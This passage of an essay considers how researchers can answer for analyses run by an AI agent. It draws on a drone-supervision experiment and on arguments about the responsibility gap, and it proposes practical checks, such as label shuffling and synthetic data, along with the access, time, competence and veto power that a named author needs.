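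Participants with one option could still reject it, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Leaving one option was also the only restriction that made decisions significantly more accurate. Before the final round, the AI always left the right action available, so a single option was always the right one and participants had no real decision to make.

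The experiment measured non-experts' feelings about a simulated crash. But it suggests that someone whose only job is to approve an AI system's result may not feel answerable for it. If so, a rule that makes that person responsible would fail to create the sense of responsibility that is supposed to lead them to correct errors.

Faas and colleagues relate their findings to two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility. A person must have helped to cause the outcome and must have understood the situation well enough. If these conditions are right, an author who had no way of finding an error is not at fault for it just because she signed the paper, though a journal can still demand that she explain it. The objection to named responsibility is then moral as well as practical.

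### What an author can answer for

A good reply to this objection is that our researcher has more choice than a reactor operator. The operator has to act within minutes on whatever his instruments show, but she can wait a month, ask a colleague or drop the result. She also chose to use the AI system. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes a similar argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm about automated cars. The car may do most of the driving, but humans set its goals and supervise it, so they should answer for the harm it causes.

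On this view, an author doesn't have to be able to repeat every step. Scientists already publish measurements from instruments they couldn't build. They can answer for whether the instrument suited the task, whether someone had calibrated it, and how confidently they state the result. The researcher can likewise explain why she had an AI system run the analysis, who checked which parts, and what nobody could check.

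This seems right, but it makes her responsible for less than many rules require. She answers for publishing on the evidence she had, not for the correctness of every line of code. The reply also holds only if she had a choice. A student whose professor picked the agent and wants the paper submitted by Friday can't answer for either decision. And "I arranged checks" can be as empty as "I take full responsibility" unless she says what the checks were.

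Suppose the group now attempts an analysis that none of them fully understands. The AI agent combines the blood pressures with genetic data and a year of recordings from light sensors on the workers' wrists, using a statistical method it assembled for the purpose. The statistician knows no genetics, the doctors can't follow the statistics, and nobody knows the sensors.

They could find an expert for each part, but the errors may be in how the parts are combined. If the sensors stay on winter time all year and the clinics' rosters switch to summer time, the agent will match light to the wrong hour of the shift for months. The sensor expert and the doctor will each find their own records correct, so someone has to be responsible for comparing the two.

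They can also test the whole analysis without understanding it. They can shuffle the labels "night" and "day" at random and run the code again, which should leave almost no difference between the groups. In the original study, this would have exposed the 999s. With a thousand workers in each group and a typical spread of 15 points, the shuffled groups would usually differ by less than a point. Twenty 999s in the data would raise the typical difference to about four points, in either direction. They can also make up data in which night work raises blood pressure by exactly 3 points and check whether the analysis gives that figure.

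Neither test can show whether to adjust for body weight. When the authors invent the workers, they have to decide whether night work causes weight gain. If they get that wrong, a mistaken analysis can still pass.

The reply therefore works for this analysis if experts examine the parts, someone examines the connections, and the analysis passes its tests. Our researcher could then reasonably sign for the decision to publish, even if she understood less than half of the method. If she can't find the experts and the tests don't cover what matters, she can only withhold the result or publish it with a prominent statement that nobody has verified it. A declaration that she had verified it would be false, and her knowledge of that could bring her closer to recklessness under the American misconduct rules.

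### What has to come with the name

A person who answers for an analysis needs access to the original data, the cleaned data and the code, but journals' access rules mostly concern the data. If an agent worked in several steps, she also needs a log of them. Otherwise she may be like the operators at Three Mile Island, who had many instruments but none that measured the water level they needed to know.

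The named person needs time to check the work, and somebody has to set that time aside well before the deadline. A professor who signs twenty papers a year and spends two days checking each needs forty working days. If she has only ten, she can check five of the papers, and those are the only ones she can answer for.

She also needs enough competence for the particular check, or colleagues who have it and will tell her plainly what they couldn't assess. In Douer and Meyer's figures for the strong aid, greater ability raises the ideal share from 12% to 47%. Naming a less able person leaves it at 12% and may tempt her to interfere.

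Finally, the named person must be able to block publication. The people overseeing the drone could refuse every option, but refusing would not have prevented a crash. Similarly, an author's refusal does not stop publication if her colleagues can delete her name and submit the paper anyway. The authors could agree in writing, before the analysis starts, that they will not submit the paper until someone has resolved her objection.

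In the six-author study, the student has the code and perhaps the time, but she can't stop the professor from submitting. The professor can stop the paper but hasn't opened the file. Our researcher leads the study and has the data, so she is the best person to name as responsible if the others give her two days, the student's code and a doctor she can reach by phone.
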